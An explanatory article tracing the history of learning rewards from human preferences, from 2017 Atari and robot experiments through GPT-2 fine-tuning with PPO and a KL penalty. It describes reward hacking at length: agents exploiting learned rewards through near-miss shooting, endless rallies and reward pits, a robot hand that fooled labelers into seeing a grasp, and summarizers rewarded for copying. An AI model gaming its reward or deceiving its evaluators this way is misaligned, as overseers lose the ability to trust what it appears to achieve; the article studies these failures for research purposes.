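This method saves time more than it saves labels. At two seconds per pair, labeling is about twice as fast as it was for the 2017 backflip. In tests with simulated users on six tasks, choosing and comparing groups produced better policies than comparing ordinary pairs. But when Kompatscher and colleagues gave both methods the same number of pairs, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

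Combining human choices with a language model requires the fewest choices. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes six reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and a person picks the best and worst from videos. The model then revises its code, and the cycle runs five times. Picking the best of six takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner takes another four, for a total of 49. Each choice requires much more computing than a choice between two clips did in 2017, because a full experiment trains 30 agents.

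Yu and colleagues used this method to make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human", a goal that is hard to put into numbers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes one such trial. In the first round, the volunteer passed over a humanoid that got off the ground by lifting a leg and chose one that tried to jump with both legs but stayed on the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its body before jumping. As with the Ant and Enduro in 2017, the volunteer was rewarding steps toward the goal.

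The same trial included a simple measure of success that the backflip experiment lacked, a vote by 20 volunteers. They watched two videos in random order, one of the human-guided jump and one from a method in which a language model made the choices, and 17 preferred the human-guided jump. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. Because the volunteers compared only two videos, their votes don't show how reliably either method produces a good jump.

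### A real drone

In the most convincing recent result, a policy trained in simulation flew continuous vertical loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained the policy using 1,000 human labels on 1.25-second clips. Training and labeling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. With the same settings and no hand-written reward, they also taught the drone a vertical figure eight.

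Their method keeps the 2017 loop but treats the reward for each step as uncertain. It also encourages exploration by giving the agent a bonus for reaching situations where its five reward models disagree. With synthetic labels, it reached 88% of the score of a policy trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a more standard version of the 2017 method. Each figure is an average of three runs, and results varied widely between runs.

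The hand-written reward increased with speed around a circle and included penalties for leaving the vertical plane or giving jerky commands. Its designer also labeled the clips, and excluding ties, the reward matched the designer's choices only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a maneuver by qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to write into a formula. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement could be noise, since many pairs may have been close calls and the study did not test how often the labeler would give the same answer twice.

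The drone's labeler was thus as expert as the researchers who had taught the backflip. Adikari and colleagues also did their own labeling in 2026, when they taught a simulated cheetah a fast, bounding run and a calm, low gait. Each of the two teachers answered 200 questions in under half an hour. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept because the teachers knew the method. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from human preferences still uses synthetic labels because human labels are expensive, except in a few demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

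## 2017 and 2018: reward hacking in the first experiments

In 2017 and 2018, some agents earned a high predicted reward for unwanted behavior. These failures had three causes: an agent can reach situations on which the reward model has no data, the people judging the clips can misread them, or the judges can understand the clips but reward something other than the designer's goal. The researchers' main remedy was to keep collecting human feedback during training, which works much better against missing data than against the other two causes.

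### Pong: an endless rally

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, before the agent had learned anything. Sometimes the resulting Pong agent avoided losing points but didn't score any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. A program supplied the labels, so human error can't explain this. A shortage of labels probably can't either, since the Atari ablations used 5,000 for pretraining, according to the appendix, compared with 5,500 in a normal run.

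The labels caused the problem because they were all for clips of an untrained agent. Such an agent misses the ball most of the time, so the clips showed many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on these clips might learn to give −1 for a lost point and about 0 for everything else, including a won point. Winning a point would then earn nothing and lead to a new serve, after which the agent might lose a point. An endless rally would also earn nothing but carry no such risk, so no other policy could do better.

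The paper's explanation is roughly that the agent met new situations as it improved, and a reward model trained on the old ones captured only part of the true reward. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues instead emphasize that when feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring, and the reward model overestimates the reward in some situations nobody has judged. Clips of the agent's early play would hardly ever contain a long rally. If the reward model overrates long rallies, the agent gains by keeping the ball in play. The two explanations are compatible, and neither publication reports the predicted rewards needed to tell which error mattered more.

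An endless rally keeps the game's score at 0 because neither side wins a point. That is better than the expert tester's average of −8 but far below the 20 of a well-trained agent.

Errors of this kind do more harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction. Training steers the policy away from situations that the reward model scores too low and toward those it scores too high, so the agent ends up where the model most overestimates the reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this to be the general pattern in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Training on a wrongly learned reward drove policies away from the reward model's training data and into situations where predicted rewards were high but true rewards were low.

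*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) compares such errors to adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. An agent has less freedom than someone editing an image, because it has to produce the misleading observations by acting in its environment. But it may still find them, because it tries many actions over millions of steps.

### A successful reward model, frozen

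In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues directly tested how well a learned reward works when nobody corrects it. They used six Atari games from the 2017 experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that explores at random rarely makes progress in them.

Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so most agents also learned from three to nine games recorded by the expert tester. The reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, estimates the long-term value of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During an initial imitation phase, an extra loss pushed the estimate for the expert's action at least 1 above the estimates for all other actions. The agent then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. After each round, the system collected new comparisons and trained the reward model further.

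With the full schedule, an agent received 500 labels at the start and 6,300 during training. In some runs the system also generated 1,000 labels automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. The system recalculated the rewards for stored experience each time DQN drew on it.

With synthetic labels and the extra automatic ones, this worked fairly well on the three new games:

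| Game | Score with learned reward | Score with true reward | Expert's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, even though its reward was good from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves, one run per game, show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapses.

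In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike explained what happened in Hero, where the player earns points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model still scored the moment as if the shot were about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a list of such cases, reports that in Montezuma's Revenge the agent kept moving toward a key without taking it, and that in Private Eye it kept looking left and right.

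In both the Hero and Montezuma's Revenge loopholes, the agent gets reward for almost doing something. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing in the learned reward. This imprecision is a natural result of learning from whole clips, since a clip in which a spider dies also shows the shot travelling toward it.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 when a shot is about to hit and another 0.5 when the spider dies. A kill earns 1 and removes the spider, while ten near misses earn 5. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that the same blurring of rewards helped their agents on the robot tasks by rewarding them earlier. It can help or hurt, depending on whether the agent can collect the early reward repeatedly without finishing the task.

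Rewards written by hand have this problem too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a boat-racing agent rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. They note that reward shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means that an agent moving away from the goal loses what it gained by approaching, so going in a loop earns nothing. The 2017 method does not ensure that a learned reward has this property.

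The frozen test was also harder on the reward model than the original runs, in which each version guided the agent for only 100,000 steps. The new agent trained on a single version for 50 million steps, 500 times as long, and had far more opportunity to find a loophole and settle on it.

### The grasping robot

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

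OpenAI's post is the only first-hand account of the grasping failure. It shows with a short animation that such a failure can occur, but doesn't give the number of labels the robot received, the number of runs or how often the failure happened. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, but that paper has no grasping task.

A flat image doesn't show how far the hand is from the camera. A hand in front of an object can therefore look like a hand around it, and a person who mistakes it for a grasp will give both the same label. The reward model can then predict every label correctly and still reward the wrong behavior. If holding the hand in front of the object is easier to learn than grasping it, reinforcement learning will produce that behavior first.

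*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical account of this problem. When people see only part of what happens, RLHF favors policies that maximize how good events "look to the human" (J_obs in the paper). Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a fake one 0, and a labeler believes that 90% of images with a hand over the object show real grasps. Both kinds of grasp then have an apparent value of 0.9, so RLHF gives the agent no incentive to learn the real one.

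The paper proves that a policy that maximizes J_obs but not the true reward must fail in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate the policy's performance, as they did with the robot hand. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true reward to make its good behavior more visible, as a robot would if it wasted time holding every object up to the camera.

OpenAI solved the problem for this robot by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. People could then tell real grasps from fake ones and label them differently. The fix was sensible, but it required someone to notice the trick and know what information the labelers lacked, which isn't very hard with a robot hand on a screen.

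### When labelers teach a different goal

Labelers can also see exactly what happened and still prefer behavior the designer did not intend. In 2017, labelers on Ant and Enduro rewarded steps toward the goal, which helped. In the 2018 experiments, similar efforts backfired in several cases.

Ibarz and colleagues report that in Pong and Breakout, where the labelers cared most about hitting the ball, it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss it, because the game restarts with a ball that is easy to hit. Hitting the ball is necessary for playing well, and someone teaching a beginner might praise it, but a reward for hits alone doesn't penalize losing the ball.

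In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. Passivity is especially likely in this game because points are rare. In most pairs of clips, neither player scores, so a death may be the only clear difference. A reward model trained on such answers learns much more about what kills the character than about what earns points, and staying put is fairly safe.

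The instructions may have contributed to this. If Ibarz and colleagues reused the full 2017 text, they told their contractors to mark down any visible death. Avoiding death is also a reasonable aim in a game. Judged by its score, the agent looks like a failure, but the labelers apparently had a different idea of what playing well means.

To encourage exploration, labelers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior. They don't describe how a pit forms, but the spider example suggests one way. If the reward model gives reward for heading toward a door, an agent can earn it repeatedly by walking toward the door, turning back and walking toward it again.

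Shaping by people therefore has a mixed record. It seems to work when the rewarded step leads to the goal, as in Enduro, or remains useful afterwards, as standing upright did for the Ant. But an agent can keep hitting a ball or approaching a door forever without achieving anything. Recorded games worked better in 2018 because they take the agent through the whole sequence, including the parts that earn nothing. In Enduro, however, where the agents played better than the tester, the demonstrations lowered their scores.

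### Random mistakes are a different problem

A labeler who presses the wrong key also gives the reward model bad data, but more labels can outweigh occasional mistakes. If 10 of 100 answers to essentially the same question are wrong, the correct answer still wins by 90 to 10, and further labels make the result clearer. But if all 100 answers favor hitting the ball over scoring, further labels only reinforce the wrong goal in the reward model.

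Random errors at the contractors' rate of 5% to 10% did little damage in most games, so they can't account for the poor results in Pong and Breakout. The reward learned from people in those two games also didn't follow the score, which suggests that the poor results came from the labelers having a different goal. However, Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished mistakes from deliberate choices when they measured the error rate.

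Both problems affected Montezuma's Revenge, since random errors alone lowered its scores significantly. This is plausibly because so few comparisons contain any information about points. If 2% of 6,800 comparisons showed the character scoring, that would be 136 comparisons. A 5% error rate on the rest would produce about 330 wrong answers, each favoring a clip for no reason. Tien and colleagues also found that noisy preferences and partial observations both make a reward model more likely to learn the wrong thing.

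### What continued feedback can correct

Both research teams concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues drew this lesson from the Pong rally. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and they consider online feedback effective against it in Atari games. When an agent begins to exploit a loophole, people see clips of the exploit and rate them poorly, and the reward model learns to score the behavior lower. The researchers compare this to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs that fooled it.

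The evidence for this is fairly good. In the 2018 experiments, the same kind of reward model produced decent scores on three games when it was updated throughout training, but the scores collapsed when it was not. In the 2019 interview, Leike said that loopholes had appeared repeatedly in experiments without online feedback.

The correction is not immediate, however. Even with online feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Delays were likely, partly because new labels became scarce, falling to about five comparisons per 100,000 steps by the end of a run. Human contractors also answered in batches about every six hours, and the agent completed about 1.2 million steps in that time.

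Comparing clips from the same stretch of training has a further drawback. If an exploit takes up a fraction f of the agent's behavior, the share of random pairs in which exactly one clip shows it is

2f(1 − f)

If clips are paired at random, the share of pairs in which only one clip shows the exploit is 18% when the agent spends a tenth of its time on the exploit and 50% when it spends half. The share is 0 when the agent does nothing else, because both clips then show the same useless behavior. The labeler presses "tie", and the reward model doesn't learn that other behavior would be better. The 2018 agents recovered, presumably because they still behaved in varied ways, but an exploit is easiest to correct before it has taken over the agent's behavior.

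A later method avoids this by comparing runs from the current agent with runs from a fixed reference policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a flawed hand-written reward and use these comparisons to learn a correction to it. When they replaced half of the pairs with pairs in which both runs came from the current agent, learning generally became less efficient and less stable, although on one task the mixture eventually did better. A program supplied the preferences, so this result concerns which pairs are informative and doesn't measure how people judge them.

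Online feedback also can't correct an error that the labelers share. If they mistake a hovering hand for a grasp, or reward hits because they want the agent to hit the ball, they will keep making the same judgments, and continued feedback will strengthen the wrong reward.

Online feedback is also limited because people can mark down bad behavior only after the agent has tried it, though this hardly matters in a video game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accordingly lists online feedback as an approach to reward hacking but not to the separate problem of preventing unacceptable outcomes. The paper describes uncertainty about whether better reward models can overcome reward hacking in practice as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

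### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

Even if online feedback keeps one agent on course, the final reward model may not be correct. The frozen test of 2018 had already raised this doubt, but it took up only half a page of the paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study to the problem, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

The researchers trained a Half-Cheetah with a version of the 2017 method, using 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. They varied how long the agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 steps (8 million in total). For each total, they ran reward learning ten times, froze each resulting reward model, and trained five new agents on it.

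More training produced better original agents but reward models that were worse at training new agents. Ranking the reward models by the original agents' performance alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of clips being compared. An agent that trains for a long time between rounds soon runs well, and after that nearly all the comparisons are between two clips of good running. In the dataset they examined from a short run, the clips covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A reward model that has mostly seen good running may be able to rank two fast strides but give poor guidance to an untrained agent flailing on the floor. The original agent no longer needed that guidance after its first rounds. This explanation fits the data they show, but they present it as a hypothesis, and they found no similar effect in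 a small grid world.

Another grid world shows how a new agent can go wrong in a place the original agent avoided. The grid has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns its reward by staying in the inner room. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes gave a very high score to some spot in it. Some new agents trained on single reward models did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

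With an average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. If one model assigns a spot a reward of 20 and the other four assign it 0, the average is 4, which is less than a reward of 10 in the inner room. The original agents did equally well with one model or five, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the benefit. This gives limited support to the ensemble of three that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 and Ibarz and colleagues dropped in 2018, because McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the grid world, and nobody ran the frozen test on the 2017 reward models.

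Someone who only wants a Half-Cheetah that runs can keep the trained agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy, not a reward. The difference matters because replacing the agent failed in these experiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists the ability to plug in a more capable agent later among the benefits of a separate reward model, along with the ability to understand what an agent is optimizing for.

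A frozen reward model doesn't always fail. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a reward model that learns from an initial stage of training and then stays frozen while the agent continues training. This was enough on tasks where the early data already captured the true reward. In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, where the early data did not, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. These reward models learned from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but as in Pong, the result depended on whether the early data covered what mattered later.

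Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the retraining test on their repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring for diabetes. New agents came close to the best possible performance on all three. The researchers then trained these agents for longer than they had trained the ones used during the repair. Performance improved further on the pandemic task, but much longer training made it worse on the glucose task. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as they used to repair the reward.

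## 2019: the method moves to text with GPT-2

Robots and Atari games were convenient test beds, but the goals people find hardest to program usually involve language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the 2017 method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, training it to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Three of the eight authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

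### A continuation in place of a clip

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 assigns each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is therefore already a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

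| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy observes | Game screen or joint positions | Prompt and the text so far |
| The policy chooses | Joystick action or torques | Next token |
| People compare | Two clips | Four continuations of the same prompt |
| The reward model scores | Every time step | The whole continuation, once |
| Policy and reward model start as | Random networks | Copies of GPT-2 |
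| Reinforcement learning algorithm | TRPO or A2C | PPO |
| Cost for moving away from the starting policy | None | KL penalty |

The story continuations were 24 tokens long and the summaries up to 75. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs the original code, the reward model takes the prompt and continuation together as input, and the software keeps only the output at the last token as the score. The discount factor is 1, so this score counts in full for the first token as well as the last.

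This avoids the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps, because a continuation has only one reward. But it also makes credit assignment harder, since that reward is the policy's only feedback on as many as 75 choices.

People chose the best of four continuations because most of the work lies in reading the prompt, and more options spread that work over more information. The probability that a person picks option b is

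P(b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)]

where each r is the reward model's score for one option. The loss is −log P(b). With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula of 2017.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale in different ways, and some could get past the quality checks by nearly always answering 7 or 8. The ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to better text. Knox and Stone had suspected the same drift in their trainers' ratings in 2009.

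### Why both networks start from GPT-2

The experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had been trained to predict text from web pages. For the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained it further on a collection of books. The policy started as an exact copy of the language model, so the first continuations people saw were already readable.

The reward model is another copy of GPT-2, with a new, randomly initialized layer that turns the network's final internal representation into a score. It starts from GPT-2 because judging a summary requires understanding language, and 60,000 choices are too few to learn English from. To keep it from memorizing those choices, the researchers trained it on each one only once, rather than hundreds of times as in 2017.

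The researchers tried several times to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, which would have saved computation and might have made the reward model harder to exploit. The attempts failed because the policy trained on far more data (2 million continuations) than the reward model (at most 60,000 labels). A shared network that saw the labels often enough to keep its reward predictions accurate also memorized them.

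### PPO and its clipped objective

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, appeared a month after the 2017 paper. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the reliability of TRPO without its complicated calculations. Instead of limiting the KL divergence between successive policies, PPO changes the quantity being maximized, so that a large change in the policy stops paying off:

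average of min[ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A is the action's advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × A | PPO's value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
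| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Making the action more likely still pays |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | No gain beyond a ratio of 1.2 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | No gain below a ratio of 0.8 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | Full pressure to make the action less likely |

The last row shows why PPO takes the minimum. If the policy has made a bad action more likely, clipping would understate the penalty, so PPO uses the unclipped value.

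Clipping lets PPO train on the same batch of behavior several times, which would otherwise often make the policy much worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on policy changes, the average was −0.39. With a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy instead of clipping, it was at most 0.74. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than A2C on almost all of them, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, more often had the best final score.

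These results made PPO a natural replacement for both algorithms used in 2017, and its simplicity matters more for a network with 774 million parameters than for a small robot controller. PPO is still in use. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its clipping as an approximation of TRPO's limit that requires less computation. Like that limit, clipping restricts each update but not the total distance the policy moves during training.

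### The KL penalty

The starting policy is now worth preserving, because it contains everything GPT-2 knows about writing. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the policy for moving away from it. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for continuation y of prompt x, the policy maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here π is the policy being trained, ρ is a fixed copy of the model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own continuations is the KL divergence between π and ρ. If the policy is ten times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary, the penalty for that summary is 2.3β.

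The paper states three purposes:

- The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, as the entropy bonus did in 2017.
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.
- In the story tasks it is part of the goal, since people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In a test without the penalty, the reward came from a program that recognizes positive product reviews. The policy soon produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" regardless of the prompt, and the program rated them 99.97% likely to be positive. An entropy bonus alone didn't help, because the policy then produced more varied gibberish.

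The penalty discourages gibberish. Suppose the original model gives each of 24 nonsense tokens a probability of 1 in 20,000. A policy that always writes them receives a penalty of about 238β, or 24 points when β is 0.1, while the nonsense in the test scored only about 8.

Models trained with the same β could still end up with quite different KL divergences from GPT-2. In some experiments the researchers therefore set a target divergence and had the program raise β when the divergence was above the target and lower β when it was below. The target was 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for positive stories and 6 for descriptive ones. Over 24 tokens, 6 nats come to 0.25 per token, so the policy typically makes each token it writes about 1.3 times as likely as the original model does.

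### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

The penalty came from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of composition. A frozen copy of the first network was the reference. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

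The same researchers generated drug-like molecules, written as strings of letters. The network scored well by producing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon, so they added penalties for both. Even then it tended to produce simple molecules full of carbon, partly because carbon was very common in the original data. A KL penalty does little to prevent an exploit that is already likely under the reference model.

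Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then used the penalty on chatbots. Their rewards came from signs in the conversation, such as how positive a user's replies were and how long the user stayed. They split the penalty into two parts:

−log[π / ρ] = log ρ − log π

The log ρ part rewards realistic words and the −log π part rewards variety. The gibberish above came from training with neither part, or with only a reward for variety.

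### What the best policy looks like

The penalized reward has an exact best policy:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π* / ρ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

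average of R = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never below zero. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
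| Weight of A | 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 | 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8 |
| Weight of B | 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.478 | 0.2 × exp(10) = 4,405 |
| Best probability of A | 0.351 | 0.0002 |
| Best probability of B | 0.649 | 0.9998 |
| Average reward | 0.649 | 0.9998 |
| Penalty, β × KL | 0.237 | 0.161 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.412 | 0.839 |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always wrote B would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.805, for a total of 0.195. That is slightly worse than the unchanged model's 0.2. The best policy makes B more likely than A but still sometimes writes A. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that the best policy almost never writes A.

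Under this formula, any text the original model could write, however unlikely, can come to dominate the trained model's output if its reward is high enough relative to β. The penalty fully rules out only text that has zero probability under the original model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Even with a perfect reward, a language model that always writes the same thing would be of little use. They admit that the argument is weaker for a task such as summarization, where one good answer per article may be enough, and that their view gives little guidance on choosing β.

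Training only approximates the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for the product-review reward, using a smaller GPT-2. They drew many continuations from the original model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After training on the usual 2 million continuations, PPO was still clearly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Style: 5,000 labels are enough

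For the story tasks, labelers chose the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" continuation. Workers hired through Scale AI did the labeling. To test the results, Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers judge each of 1,024 story excerpts and counted the majority choice.

| Model trained on 5,000 labels, compared with | Positive stories | Descriptive stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Wins 88% | Wins 86% |
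| Model trained on the product-review program | Wins 77% | Not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 labels | Wins 48% | Wins 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 labels collected online | Wins 50% | Wins 48% |

Neither quadrupling the number of labels nor collecting them during training improved the results much. GPT-2 had probably already learned what cheerful text looks like, and the labels only had to identify it as the goal. The policy seems to have found a simple recipe, since the constable smiles in all three of its published continuations of a scene at a police station.

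The model trained with the product-review program lost to the one trained on human labels, partly because the program rewards the kind of happiness found in reviews, which doesn't suit stories. In one of the losing model's continuations, a character in a Viking story declares "I love this whole room". However, the judges came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained the winning model. The researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a model can score well by learning the labelers' quirks, a problem that mattered more for summaries.

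### Summaries: copying whole sentences

Summarization took 60,000 labels, collected while the policy trained. One set of texts came from the news sites CNN and Daily Mail. The other, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), consists of Reddit posts summarized by the people who wrote them.

| Model trained on 60,000 labels, compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | Wins 96% | Wins 91% |
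| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | Wins 97% | Wins 80% |
| Human-written summaries | Wins 96% | Wins 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | Wins 45% | Wins 40% |

A model of this size could beat human writers 96% of the time because it had learned to copy, although nothing in the network's design favored copying. As the last row shows, 71% of the sentences in its TL;DR summaries came straight from the post, and 98% of those in its CNN/Daily Mail summaries came straight from the article.

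Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because the models copy selectively. The news model's summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". It isn't clear that the model learned this from the reward model, since the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

An advantage of copying is that the summaries are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and dataset themselves. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries. The model trained to imitate human summaries did so in 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries. Its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences.

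### Did the labelers take a shortcut?

Labelers had instructions to mark down information that didn't appear in the text, but none about copying. On one reading, copying was just the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied by chance, labelers chose the copied summaries because they were accurate, and training reinforced the copying.

Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a text to the human-written summary 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/Daily Mail. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the team disagreed with the labelers and found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their explanation is that labelers want to work fast, and that the quickest rule is "if the summary copies, then select it". The rule is quick because labelers can spot a copied sentence in seconds but would have to read the article to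 check a paraphrase.

The agreement rates offer some support. They show how often two people picked the same one of four options, so guessing would give 25%.

| Agreement between | Positive stories | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but according to the appendix these figures are for agreement between two labelers. On TL;DR, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't use. On the story task, they agreed with the researchers more than with each other. But the figures come from 100 questions per task, and the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could be chance.

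Later evidence differs for the two datasets. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also found that labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary on CNN/Daily Mail. This time the researchers checked by hand and generally agreed. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been right about news, since journalists put the main facts first. On Reddit posts, the better-trained labelers of 2020 rated simple copying poorly, which suggests that the 2019 labelers took a shortcut. The comparison isn't exact, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the posts for quality. Some of the unfiltered human summaries were easy to beat, such as one that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

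If the labelers did take a shortcut, the failure resembles that of the Atari agents that learned to hit the ball instead of scoring. The KL penalty did not prevent copying, because a sentence copied from the article is fluent text that already has a fairly high probability under GPT-2, just as carbon was likely in the molecules.

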